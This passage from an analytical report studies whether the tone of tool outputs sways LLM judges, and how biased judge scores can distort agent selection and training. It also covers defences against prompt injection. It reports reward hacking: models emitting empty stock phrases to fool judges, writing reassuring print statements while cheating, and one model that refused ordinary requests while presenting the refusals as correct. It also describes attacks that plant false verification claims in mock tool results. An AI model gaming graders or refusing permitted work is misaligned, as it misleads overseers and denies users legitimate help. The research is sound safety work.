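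The judge's instructions mattered as well as what it was shown. On faults that left the final reply unchanged, the 14B model's Δ fell from +1.00 to +0.69 when it saw the same steps but was asked to judge only the reply. A judge may therefore make limited use of the backup tool's output in its context if it is asked only whether the reply is good. Asking it to check every step should help it catch mistakes, but might also expose it more to the tone of each message. An evaluator who made that change would want to repeat the paired test.

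One kind of fault added a promise to the agent's reply that nothing in the run supported. The step-checking judge flagged one of the four invented promises every time, but caught the other three in only one of 42 cases, even though it had all the information it needed to notice them. So a judge can examine each tool call and still fail to compare the agent's final claims with what the tools returned.

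Mohammadi's program creates faults by editing one of the agent's calls or its reply, then runs the calls again, so every tool output is genuine. *BabelJudge* comes closer to testing altered tool outputs. It defines nine ways to damage an agent's run, one of which changes the text a tool returned, and the judge should then prefer the original run. But it reports no results for any of the nine, and its published figures cover only ordinary text answers and a single 7B judge.

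That test would also need care, because a bad tool result is not necessarily the agent's fault. Changing the backup tool's line to "20 of 40 files not copied" makes the run worse only if the agent still reports that 38 files are safe. If the reply changed to match, the agent would have honestly reported what it saw, and a judge would have no obvious reason to mark it down. Corrupting a result also changes facts rather than tone, and KC notes that the toolkit's current edits do not include shifts in style.

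### Tone in tool descriptions and web pages

A judge that calls its own tools first has to choose one, and wording can affect that choice. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, offered models two tools that did exactly the same thing and edited the description of one. Models also favour whichever tool comes first, so the researchers ran every comparison in both orders. The table shows how often models correctly used the edited tool for each correct use of the original:

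| Edit to the description | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Claim that the tool is the most effective | 4.41 | 3.19 |
| Request to use it whenever possible | 3.02 | 1.96 |
| Both together | 7.48 | 7.84 |
| Professional tone | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Casual tone | 1.09 | 0.95 |

Assertive claims and requests had large effects, but changes in tone had almost none. Across ten models, tools with a professional description had a correct usage rate of 46.6%, compared with 44.0% for those with the original description, and casual descriptions did about the same.

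This result limits the idea that tone decides close comparisons. Even when two tools were identical, rewriting one description in a different tone barely changed the choice. By contrast, GPT-4o-mini almost always chose the assertive one of two correct answers. Models may have a strong preference for confidence and a weak one for formality, in which case tone could affect a close comparison only if the judge is already sensitive to that tone. An alarmed tone could have either a strong or a weak effect.

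The sevenfold effect is also a poor guide to tool outputs because it depends partly on a request, and Syed and Yasaei found that instructions have much more effect in tool descriptions than in outputs. The more direct risk for a judge is that an assertive description leads it to consult the wrong source and grade the agent against what that source returns.

The strongest evidence that models can ignore tone comes from retrieved web pages. For *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) collected disputed yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and paragraphs from real websites that supported each answer. A model read one paragraph for each side and answered the question using only those texts. A paragraph's win rate was the share of these pairings in which the model gave the answer the paragraph supported.

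The researchers then had a model edit the paragraphs. Some edits changed the style, for example making the text more objective, technical or confident, or adding scientific references. Others made the text more obviously relevant, in one case by adding an opening line that named the question. As a control, the researchers added "Thanks for reading!" to the end. Compared with the control, the stylistic edits had a neutral or negative effect on win rates, while the edits for relevance raised them substantially.

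For tone contamination, this is encouraging but not conclusive. A negative effect still matters, because a judge that trusted a page less for its style could mark down an agent that relied on it. The experiment also used models from 2023, including LLaMA-2 and GPT-4, and had them answer questions rather than grade work. The edits didn't isolate tone, since adding references or information also changes the content. But a change of content should have made an effect easier to find, so it is informative that most of these edits had no benefit.

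Wan and colleagues also asked models to rate how convincing a paragraph was from 1 to 5, and the ratings had little correlation with the win rates. An evaluator therefore can't use a judge's rating of a page's persuasiveness to learn whether the page's tone swayed the judge.

Later work suggests that style affects credibility in some settings. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) compared how people and language models rate the credibility of a scientist and a spiritual leader who make equally empty statements. People gave the scientist higher ratings for spiritual-sounding statements, 4.34 against 3.69 on average. In ten of twelve combinations of model and prompt format, the models preferred the spiritual leader. But they rated the leader sharply lower when the statements borrowed vocabulary from physics. What mattered to the models was whether the wording suited the speaker. (Some of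 the largest gaps come from models that gave nearly the same rating every time they saw one of a few prompts, so the sizes are less reliable than the direction.)

The effect of an alarmed message on an LLM judge may depend on which tool sent it. Capitals and exclamation marks might make a smoke detector's alert more believable but a backup tool's file count less believable. A test on only one kind of tool would miss this difference.

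## How a biased verdict becomes a Goodhart failure

If an LLM judge lowers an agent's score by a fraction of a point because of capitals in a backup tool's output, one score is slightly wrong. The mistake becomes more serious when people use such scores to choose or train an agent.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, in a paper on British monetary policy, that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when someone relies on it for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separate four ways in which this can happen. To apply them to the backup example, suppose that the judge gives slightly higher scores when tool outputs are calm. (No experiment has tested this. A judge could just as well favour alarm, which would reverse the examples without changing the argument.)

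Regressional Goodhart requires only an imperfect measure. An operator who tests many backup agents and keeps the top scorer will probably get an agent that is good but also somewhat lucky, with tools that happened to return calmly worded outputs. Its score therefore overstates its quality. Something similar can happen when developers tune a judge. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a judge tuned on 15 code directories matched human labels 80% of the time on those directories, but only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54.

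Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes a measure outside the range in which it worked. In ordinary runs, calm output is a fair sign that things went well. But strong selection for calm output favors a backup tool that prints "done" whatever happens. The judge then can't tell from the tone whether the backup worked, and it no longer sees the line about the two missing files.

In the causal variant, someone acts on a correlation that has a different cause from the one they assume. A developer might notice that runs with calm tool outputs get better scores and reword the tool's error messages to sound calmer. But calm outputs and good results used to occur together because nothing had broken. Rewording the messages repairs nothing, so the score can rise while the agent's work stays the same. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example about answer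 length. Longer answers may be better on average because they are more informative, but selecting for length can produce longer answers that are no more informative.

Adversarial Goodhart involves another party with its own goal. If a company's backup tool gets more use when agents score well with it, the company has a reason to make the tool's messages cheerful. An agent trained on the judge's scores can also fall into this category, through what Manheim and Garrabrant call a cobra effect. The name comes from a story about colonial India, in which a bounty on dead cobras led people to breed them. Training makes high-scoring actions more common, and these may include using a calmly worded tool, even if the agent doesn't intend to deceive.

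### Choosing the best of 100 agents

A simple model shows how much selection can lose. Let an agent's score be

S = Q + 0.5T + N,

where Q is the quality of its work, T is the tone of its tool outputs (higher means more to the judge's liking) and N is chance. Assume that the three are independent and normally distributed around zero, with variances of 1, 1 and 0.25. The numbers are invented.

The variance of the score is 1 + 0.5² × 1 + 0.25 = 1.5, so its standard deviation is about 1.225. The highest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's expected score is 2.51 × 1.225 ≈ 3.07.

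For normal variables, the expected quality of an agent with score s is

E[Q | S = s] = s × Cov(Q, S) / Var(S) = s / 1.5.

The winner's expected quality is therefore 3.07 / 1.5 ≈ 2.05. The other 1.02 points of its score come equally from tone and chance. An evaluator who could see quality directly would choose an agent with an expected quality of 2.51. Chance alone would lower that to 2.24, and tone lowers it further to 2.05.

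The winner is still much better than the average agent, whose quality is zero, and testing more agents still helps. With 1,000 agents, the winner's expected quality is 2.65, compared with 3.24 if the evaluator could see quality directly.

This mild result depends on the normal distribution, which makes extreme tones rare. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which optimizing a measure too far is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the form depends on how often the gap between measure and goal is extreme. Suppose one agent in a hundred uses a tool whose wording adds 10 points to the agent's score, while tone has no effect on the others. A test of 100 agents then has a 63% chance of including at least one such agent. If it does, one of them will almost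 certainly win, and the winner's work will probably be close to average.

The assumption that quality and tone are independent is also doubtful, because a good agent may cause fewer errors and so receive calmer messages. If quality and tone have a correlation of 0.5, the winner's expected quality rises to 2.22, because the tone the judge rewards is a clue to quality. With a correlation of −0.5, expected quality falls to 1.88.

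The result depends most on the weight of 0.5, which means that a difference in tone counts half as much as an equal difference in quality. With a weight of 0.1, the winner's expected quality is 2.23, almost the same as with no tone effect. Recent tests of restyled answers mostly found small effects, which suggests a low weight, but nobody has estimated one for tool outputs.

### Training an agent on the score

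Selection can only choose among existing agents, whereas training changes what an agent does. In a second model, an agent divides its effort between quality q and tone t. It maximises the judge's score, q + 0.5t, under the effort limit

q² + 0.1t² = 1.

The squares make each further improvement harder than the last, and the factor of 0.1 makes tone easy to change. At first the agent puts all its effort into quality, so q = 1, t = 0 and the score is 1.

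At the best-scoring point, a little more effort must add the same amount to the score whether it goes into quality or tone. Otherwise the agent could gain by moving effort from one to the other. A small increase in q adds 1 to the score per unit and costs 2q in effort, while a small increase in t adds 0.5 and costs 0.2t. Setting the two returns equal gives

1 / 2q = 0.5 / 0.2t, so t = 5q.

Putting this into the effort limit gives q² + 2.5q² = 1, so q = 1/√3.5 ≈ 0.53 and t ≈ 2.67. The score is √3.5 ≈ 1.87. Training on the score has nearly doubled it and nearly halved the quality of the work.

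The path from the first point to the last is uneven:

| Tone | Quality | Score | Share of effort spent on tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.95 | 1.45 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.77 | 1.77 | 40% |
| 2.67 | 0.53 | 1.87 | 71% |

At first the score rises quickly and quality falls only a little. Between the last two rows, the score rises by only 0.10 while quality falls by 0.24. Stopping early would avoid most of the drop in quality, but nobody could tell from the score when to stop, because it rises throughout.

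If tone has weight b and changing it takes effort c, the final quality is 1/√(1 + b²/c). With b = 0.1 and c still at 0.1, quality falls only to 0.95. If changing tone takes a tenth of that effort, so that c = 0.01, quality falls to 0.71. A weak bias can therefore do considerable harm when exploiting it takes almost no effort.

The effort limit is the least realistic assumption. An agent that switches to a calmer backup tool doesn't necessarily get worse at finding missing files. If tone and quality don't compete, training raises the score through tone and leaves quality unchanged, so the score is misleading but the work is no worse. The model also assumes that tone can grow without limit and that the judge rewards each extra unit equally. If tone could go no higher than 1, quality would fall only to 0.95. Finally, the model assumes that the agent starts with the best quality it can reach.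 Real agents usually have room to improve when training begins, so a biased judge may prevent improvement rather than cause a decline.

### When all agents get the same tool text

In both models, tone differs between agents or is under the agent's control. If every backup agent reads the same tool message, and the message moves all their scores equally, their ranking by average score stays the same.

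A uniform severity shift doesn't change how agents rank by average score, but it can change their pass rates and any ranking based on them. For example, if agent A scores 5.0 and 9.0 on two tasks, agent B scores 6.1 on both, and the pass mark is 6, B passes twice and A once. If an alarmed message lowers every score by 0.2, A still passes once but B doesn't pass at all. The ranking by passes reverses, although A has the higher average both before and after.

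Some training methods cancel a uniform shift. In GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning, the model attempts each task several times and learns from how each attempt compares with the others. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, write this comparison as

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / (std(r) + ε),

where rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, the mean and standard deviation cover all attempts at the task, and ε is a small constant. If the tool's tone adds half a point to every attempt, the mean also rises by half a point and Aᵢ stays the same.

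This protection is weaker when the reward is only pass or fail. If four attempts score 5.2, 5.6, 5.8 and 6.3 and the pass mark is 6, training reinforces only the best one. A calm message that adds 0.5 to each score makes three attempts pass, and one that adds 1 makes all four pass, so the model learns nothing from the task.

Training on filtered runs involves no such comparison within a task. Lù and Reddy's smaller web agent, for example, learned from every run that a judge had labelled successful. If calm pages made such a judge more lenient, flawed runs from calm websites would enter the training data more often than flawed runs from alarming ones.

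### How agents can influence tool text

An agent can influence what the judge reads even though it doesn't write the backup tool's messages. It may be able to choose between a terse backup program and a dramatic one, or turn off warnings. It can look up exit code 3 in the manual or in an angry forum thread. Its search terms also affect the tone of the results, since "backup disaster" will probably bring up more alarming pages than "exit code 3".

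The agent has the most control over tool output when it writes the program that produces it. If it writes a script to copy the two missing files, it also writes the messages the script prints, which the judge receives as tool output. Such messages can also make false claims, like the invented progress in *Gaming the Judge*. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found that reassuring print statements became more common in a coding model's cheating answers when an LLM judge monitored its training. However, that judge read the statements in the code rather than as returned output.

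Having influence is not enough, because training can reinforce a behaviour only if the agent tries it and the judge rewards it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine these two conditions in a quantity they call exposure:

exposure = N × p × f.

Here N is the number of responses in a training step, p is how often the starting model produces a given pattern, and f is how often the judge wrongly accepts it. A small model was first taught to produce 14 kinds of empty or irrelevant answer at different low rates, then trained on mathematics problems with an LLM judge as the only source of reward. It learned to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. The pattern it exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12, but was the one the judge accepted most often in only 6. Without the first stage of training, the model almost never produced such answers (19 times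 in 174,760 responses) and didn't learn to exploit the judge within 300 steps.

Tone could affect many of an agent's choices, because agents choose between tools and search terms all the time, but the judge might react to it only weakly. When an agent chooses between two actions, training pushes it towards the first by an average amount roughly proportional to p(1 − p)d, where p is the probability that it picks the first action and d is the extra reward that action earns. Suppose an agent picks the calmer of two equally good tools half the time, and calm raises its chance of passing by 2 percentage points. The push is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.005. If the agent gives an empty answer once in 50 attempts, and doing so raises its chance of passing by 40 points, the push is 0.02 × 0.98 × 0.4 ≈ 0.008. Training could therefore reinforce a slight bias that affects a common choice almost as strongly as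 a glaring flaw that the agent rarely finds. However, the signal from tone would be much noisier, and any real difference in how well the two tools work could easily outweigh it.

Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation only on hard problems, and the reason should apply to tone as well. GRPO gives an attempt an advantage of about 2.5 if it is the only one in a group of eight to earn a reward, but only about 0.5 if six of them earn one. On a backup fault that the agent can hardly ever fix, a lucky pass that came from a calm message would therefore have a large influence on what the agent learns.

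### What happens when models train against judges

Researchers sometimes discover a judge's weaknesses only after a model in training has exploited them. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu et al., 2025) describes a training run in which Qwen2.5-72B judged a model's answers by comparing them with reference answers. The model stopped solving problems and produced only stock phrases that introduce a solution, which the judge marked as correct. Its responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. According to Gupta and Joshi, 94% of the model's outputs were eventually the same short phrase.

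Zhao and colleagues then gave many judges ten responses with no content, such as a lone punctuation mark or an introductory phrase, on problems from five benchmarks. The table shows how often six of the judges wrongly accepted them:

| Judge | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
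| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Master-RM-7B (repaired) | 0.1% | 2.9% |

On ordinary answers, Qwen2.5-72B agreed closely with human graders (Cohen's kappa of 0.88), so a standard accuracy test would not have revealed its reaction to empty answers. This resembles extremal Goodhart, because training pushed the model towards answers unlike those people normally use to check a judge.

To build the repaired judge, Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each and labelled them all as wrong. They added these to 160,000 existing training examples. The resulting judge accepted almost no empty answers, and its agreement with human graders had a kappa of 0.90, so it hadn't simply become stricter. Step-by-step reasoning combined with a majority vote of five was much less dependable. It reduced the average error of Qwen2.5-72B from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised that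 of the 7B version from 12.6% to 40.4%.

The amount of error in a judge's verdicts matters less than whether the model can learn to cause it. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and the model still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% under correct rewards. In another, a checker wrongly accepted any answer that contained a certain word, and the model's accuracy fell to 0.6%, from 85.6% with a sound checker. When the word worked only half the time, the model didn't exploit it, because solving the problem earned more reward. But an agent can use a tool with calm output and also solve the problem, so even a small bonus for calm could be worth pursuing.

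Less obvious mistakes can also accumulate. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on medical and scientific questions with judges that checked each answer against a list of criteria. At regular intervals, they had three stronger judges recheck the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the stronger judges unanimously rejected 39% of these criteria on medical questions early in training and 65% by the end. With the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. The errors came from lenient reading, such as accepting a criterion that the answer only half met. On a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weaker judge peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its improvement.

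A stronger judge won't always reveal the problem. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b as a reference judge and trained smaller judges to imitate it. Some of the smaller judges gave scores without reasoning first. Models trained with these judges eventually earned nearly full marks from them, but their scores from the reference judge fell. Using larger judges of this kind only delayed the fall. Models trained with judges that reasoned first kept earning higher scores from the reference judge too. But when the researchers read the answers of one of these models, based on Llama 3.1 8B, they found that it refused ordinary requests and added text presenting the refusals as correct.

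The same model also fooled GPT-4.1, which, as the judge on a public creative-writing benchmark, scored it at 89.6%, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. Rewriting the reference judge's instructions to target the trick didn't stop it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* warned in 2022 that models might one day become capable of such adversarial strategies, though the models it studied were too weak for them. By 2026, a model with only 8 billion parameters had found one through ordinary training.

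### Whether training exploits tone

Models also learn to exploit style. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), training under several judges made responses much longer. With one of those judges, a length penalty kept responses short without lowering the reward, so the extra length apparently hadn't improved that judge's scores. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a program that improves an agent's instructions by trial and error. The program detected that the judge rewarded certain terms and had the agent add them to every explanation, which raised the score without adding meaning. *Turning Bias into Bugs* (ICML 2026) found that a program could learn which style changes a judge rewards and use them to raise scores by 1 to 2 points on a 9-point scale while preserving the meaning.

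*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment to training on tone. They describe a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise, as in the selection model above. Since nobody can observe true quality directly, they created a bias of known size. One judge scored the work, and a second added 0.5 whenever it detected a chosen feature, which for the tone bias was a phrase of blessing or good wishes. The first judge's score alone served as the measure of quality.

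On health questions, the model (Qwen3-4B) began to exploit the tone bonus at about step 68, before it exploited any of the other biases. It never exploited the bonus on a second dataset, which tested instruction following. Wang and colleagues suspect that good wishes were too rare there for the model to discover that they increased its reward. This fits Lyu and colleagues' account, in which a model must produce a pattern before training can reinforce it.

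Their health benchmark shows what the bonuses cost:

| Model | Score on HealthBench |
|---|---|
| Before training | 42.8 |
| Trained without an added bias | 47.4 |
| Trained with a bonus for certain words | 44.4 |
| Trained with a bonus for good wishes | 43.2 |
| Trained with a bonus for self-praise | 36.1 |

With the tone bonus, the model lost nearly all the improvement it would otherwise have gained from training, but it didn't become worse than before, as it did with self-praise. The tone result is milder than that in the effort model, where quality fell by almost half, and it supports the suspicion that a biased judge may mainly waste training.

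However, the bonus was very large. A score above 0.5 from the first judge counted as success, so a few kind words could raise the score as much as an adequate answer. A judge's natural bias toward tone is probably much weaker. The model also wrote the rewarded phrases in its own replies.

None of these studies shows an agent learning to exploit the tone of tool outputs, but they make it plausible that an agent could learn this in training if the judge reacts to that tone and the agent can influence it. To test this directly, researchers could give agents two backup tools that report the same facts in different tones, train the agents on a judge's scores, and record whether they come to prefer one tool. They could train a second group on scores from a judge that sees both tools' messages in the same neutral wording. Comparing the two groups would show how much of the preference came from the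 judge's reaction to tone.

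## Keeping tool text from steering the judge

The experiment proposed above needs a judge that sees both backup tools' messages in the same neutral wording. Rewording them is one form of input isolation, which is any method that lets a judge use the facts in untrusted text while limiting the text's other influence. If isolation worked perfectly, an agent would gain nothing from choosing the calmer tool.

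Most of these methods come from work on prompt injection, so researchers have tested them against instructions planted in emails and web pages, not against error messages with an alarmed tone. We mostly have to infer how well they would block tone. The table shows what the judge of the backup run would receive under each method, with the methods ordered roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Method | What the judge receives |
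|---|---|
| No isolation | EXIT CODE 3!! 2 OF 40 FILES NOT COPIED!! |
| Tool message | The same text, in a message with the role "tool" |
| Delimiting | «EXIT CODE 3!! 2 OF 40 FILES NOT COPIED!!» |
| Datamarking | EXIT^CODE^3!!^2^OF^40^FILES^NOT^COPIED!! |
| Neutral rewriting | The backup ended with exit code 3. It did not copy 2 of 40 files. |
| Fixed form | exit code: 3; files: 40; not copied: 2 |
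| Withholding | Nothing from the tool |
| Final-state check | Files in the backup folder: 38 |

The capitals reach the judge in each of the first four rows.

### Tool messages and the instruction hierarchy

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, includes a version of the instruction hierarchy. It ranks developer messages between system and user messages and gives tool messages "No Authority". A model should ignore instructions in a tool message unless a higher-ranking instruction gives them authority. Lower-ranking text also shouldn't influence how the model interprets higher-ranking rules, even if that text includes a warning that thousands of people will die.

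OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged, although Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes it as updated. Tool messages therefore presumably still have no authority. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German trade article, a new section on context also covers tool results, and under it models should not use context merely because it is available. This is slightly more relevant to tone, but the section is mostly about memories and users' preferences.

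Even a judge that followed this ranking perfectly would be only partly protected. In the notation J(x, C), the ranking protects the grading criteria C from anything in the tool outputs x, so an urgent log line couldn't make the judge adopt a stricter criterion. But the judge is supposed to use x as evidence, and the ranking doesn't determine how much weight to give evidence written in an alarmed tone.

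Many judges don't use the ranking at all, because their developers paste the work under evaluation into the user's message, next to the question. In *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs*, Gros and Gleave (2026) of FAR.AI instead presented the work as the result of a tool call the judge never actually made, because tool results should have the least authority. They expected this to make judges harder to manipulate.

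Seven models served as judges on three kinds of task: deciding whether an answer to a school mathematics problem matched the reference answer, scoring a chatbot's reply from 1 to 10, and choosing the better of two replies. The attack replaced a real answer with text designed only to win a good verdict. It succeeded if the judge marked the text correct, gave it at least 5, or preferred it to a reply from OpenAI's o3-mini.

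For each combination of task, model and prompt layout, three other language models searched for attacks, six times each. The attacking model proposed a text, received its success rate on 20 questions, and tried again for seven rounds. Gros and Gleave then tested the best text from each search on 60 new questions. They ran a separate search for every layout because an attack tuned to one layout could make the others look safer than they are.

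The table gives the average success rate of the attacks on mathematics grading, where the layouts differed most clearly:

| Layout | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.4-mini, with more reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in the user's message | 28% | 71% | 25% |
| Instructions in the system message, answer in the user's | 43% | 75% | 25% |
| The same, with a warning not to trust the answer | 2% | 65% | 11% |
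| Answer in a mock tool result | 60% | 97% | 27% |
| The same, with a warning | 63% | 94% | 8% |

Moving the answer into a mock tool result made GPT-5.4 easier to fool. A warning almost completely protected it when the answer was in the user's message, but didn't help when the answer was in the tool result. The best attacks were also stronger than the averages suggest. With the answer in the mock tool result and no warning, a quarter of the searches found a text that fooled GPT-5.4 at least 97% of the time.

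Gros and Gleave compared a tool layout with one without tools 60 times across all tasks and models. The tool layout was more vulnerable in 29 comparisons and less vulnerable in 1, with no clear difference in the other 30. The harm is less general than this count suggests, because mathematics grading accounts for 17 of the 29 and Qwen3-8B, the weakest model, accounts for another 6. In the remaining 33 comparisons, the tool layout was more vulnerable in only 6, though it was never clearly less vulnerable.

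On the 1-to-10 task, much of the attackers' success came from the program that read the judge's score. It took the first number in square brackets, so a judge that quoted the attackers' demand for full marks before giving its own low score counted as fooled. Gros and Gleave repeated the search with a program that took the last number instead. The attacks' success rate against Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 81% to 1% when the reply was in the user's message, but only from 82% to 21% when it was in a tool result. With the last-number program, the tool layout was more vulnerable in 11 of 18 comparisons.

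Warnings had uneven effects on other models too. In 42 comparisons with and without a warning, the warning clearly helped in 7 and clearly hurt in 3. In the mathematics task, a warning cut attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 through the mock tool from 91% to 28%. More reasoning helped GPT-5.4-mini in every layout and nearly removed the tool layout's disadvantage. However, Gros and Gleave reused attacks they had found against the model's default setting, and a new search against the reasoning version might have found better ones.

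Attacks can be more effective when they come from the tool role, even though it is the least trusted. The successful attacks on mathematics grading typically repeated the desired verdict, then either claimed that a check had already confirmed the answer or posed as an authority. Gros and Gleave suggest that models learn in training to treat tools as sources of truth, since a program's result is usually more reliable than a user's memory or the model's own. A false claim of verification may therefore be more credible when it comes from a tool. Kawada and Kellis's arithmetic results support this explanation, since all nine of their models adopted a wrong answer more often when a tool supplied it.

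An earlier test found the opposite for direct instructions. It put the data in the output of a dummy tool, and GPT-4o-mini followed the planted instructions only 1% of the time. The two results are compatible because that test used one simple kind of attack and no judging task. Putting text in the tool role can make a model less likely to follow the text's instructions but more likely to believe its claims.

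The experiment didn't test tone, and the attacks contained too many orders and claims to isolate its effect. If alarm works by making a fact seem more credible or important, the tool role could strengthen that effect. That would matter most for judges that run their own searches, because their evidence already arrives as tool results.

Attacks rarely won the pairwise comparison, the safest task in this experiment, perhaps because the attacker used one fixed text and didn't know whether it would come first or second. But pairwise comparison may also be the riskiest task for tone. Datta and Baitalik found that assertive wording decided nearly every verdict in close comparisons, so an evaluator who switched to pairwise judging to resist planted orders could make the tone problem worse.

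The mock tool did little harm to the judges' accuracy on ordinary answers. Every model graded mathematics with at least 99.5% accuracy in all five layouts. The main exception was Qwen3-8B, which preferred the weaker of two genuine replies in 33% of pairwise comparisons with the mock tool and 16% without it.

### Marking text and training models to treat it as data

Spotlighting marks untrusted text to show the model where it begins and ends. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024) describes delimiting, which puts special characters around the text, datamarking, which replaces every space with a special character, and a third version that encodes the text. The system prompt explains the marks and tells the model not to follow instructions in the marked text. In *RAISED* (2026), a study of prompt injection in agents, the delimiting version wraps each tool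 response separately. Spotlighting is easy to add to a judge because it needs no training or second model.

Marking tool text may work more because of the marks themselves than because of the explanation that comes with them. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) inserted a marker into emails every eight characters and found that this worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of planted instructions, which made the model less likely to react to them. The model still summarized the emails about as well.

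Breaking up tokens might also slightly weaken the effect of an alarming word. But a model that can still summarise an angry email can presumably detect its anger, and a judge needs to understand tool outputs at least as well as a summariser does. In the backup example, the marks leave every capital and exclamation mark in place, and could even draw the judge's attention to the line.

StruQ and SecAlign, two defences published in 2025, fine-tune a model to keep instructions separate from data. StruQ trains a model on examples in which the data contain a planted order and the correct response ignores it. SecAlign trains the model to prefer a response that ignores the order over one that obeys it. Both require fine-tuning the judge, which a developer who rents one from another company may be unable to do.

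For a judge, successful training of this kind would mean that

J(x + order, C) = J(x, C).

To be free of tone contamination, a judge must satisfy a second equation, J(x′, C) = J(x, C), where x′ differs from x only in tone. A judge that ignores every order in a tool output but takes off 0.2 points for capital letters satisfies the first equation and violates the second. The training doesn't directly penalize this deduction, because the two responses the judge learns to tell apart differ in whether they obey an order. The judge might learn to treat data with detachment in general as a side effect, but a developer would have to test for that.

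Newer models may obey planted orders less often than the models in Gros and Gleave's experiment. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker, trained through self-play, that the company used to make its models more robust. It reports that OpenAI's latest models have saturated the commonly used robustness tests. This is encouraging for evaluators worried about injection, but it doesn't show how those models react to an error message in capitals.

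A stricter defence called CaMeL works out an agent's plan from the trusted request before any untrusted text arrives, so the text can't change the plan. This suits agents because most of the danger lies in their actions. It would help a judge much less, because a judge's plan is usually fixed anyway (read the run, compare it with the criteria, give a grade) and the grade has to depend on the untrusted text.

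### Passing on only the facts

If the judge must depend on the text, an evaluator can limit which parts of it the judge sees. An extractor, which may be a program or another language model, reads each tool output and fills in a fixed form. For the backup tool, the form could have fields for the exit code, the number of files and the number not copied. Both versions of the message then produce the same record, with exit code 3, 40 files and 2 not copied.

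If the extractor E returns the same output for the plain version x and the urgent version x′, so that E(x) = E(x′), the judge receives the same input for both, and its verdicts on them follow the same distribution. This holds for any judge, however sensitive it is to tone. Mohammadi used the same reasoning to prove that a judge can't detect a fault that leaves no trace in its input. That limitation is useful here because tone shouldn't affect the verdict.

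It also gives a simple bound. Tone in the tool outputs can affect the verdict only when it changes the record, so

flip rate ≤ noise floor + P(E(x) ≠ E(x′)),

if the noise floor is measured on the plain records. Suppose that an extractor returns different records for 3 of 100 pairs of tool outputs. At most 3 verdicts in 100 can then change because of tone, beyond those that change by chance. A tester can count the differing records without running the judge at all.

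Identical records are easy to achieve with a form that drops everything, so the form must also keep what matters. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, give a condition for this, which they adapt from the theory of control systems. Let w be the material that the work had to respect, h(w) what the judge gets to know of it, and a(y, w) whether a piece of work y is acceptable given w. The judge knows enough if

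h(w) = h(w′) implies a(y, w) = a(y, w′) for every y.

The form may merge two tool outputs only if every reply deserves the same verdict under both. For example, it may merge "2 of 40 files not copied" with the same line in capitals, but not with "20 of 40 files not copied", because a reply that says 38 files are safe is right in the first case and wrong in the second.

This condition is hard to meet because it must hold for every y. Suppose the backup tool also prints that the source disk had 14 read errors, but the designer of the form didn't anticipate this. The record is still 3, 40, 2. The omission may do little harm if the agent mentions the disk errors, but if the agent tells the user the disk is healthy, the judge has lost the only evidence that the reply is false. A field for "anything else important" would help, but if the extractor copies the line word for word, the judge is exposed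 to its tone again.

A form can also drop severity that the tool assigned on purpose. An extractor told to remove alarming language might discard a log level such as CRITICAL as mere emphasis, so the form should have a field for the level. That field won't help much if a programmer conveyed a suspicion about failing disks only through capitals. If the suspicion matters to the grade, someone has to write it into the manual or the grading criteria.

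A language model that fills in the form can itself react to tone. Numbers are fairly safe, but a field such as "severity: low, medium or high" requires judgement, and capital letters in the tool output might lead the model to write "high" instead of "medium". The judge would then receive the influence of tone as a plain-looking fact, and anyone who inspected its input would find nothing alarming. A field with three values can carry at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits of information, but that is enough to change a pass-or-fail verdict, which is only one bit.

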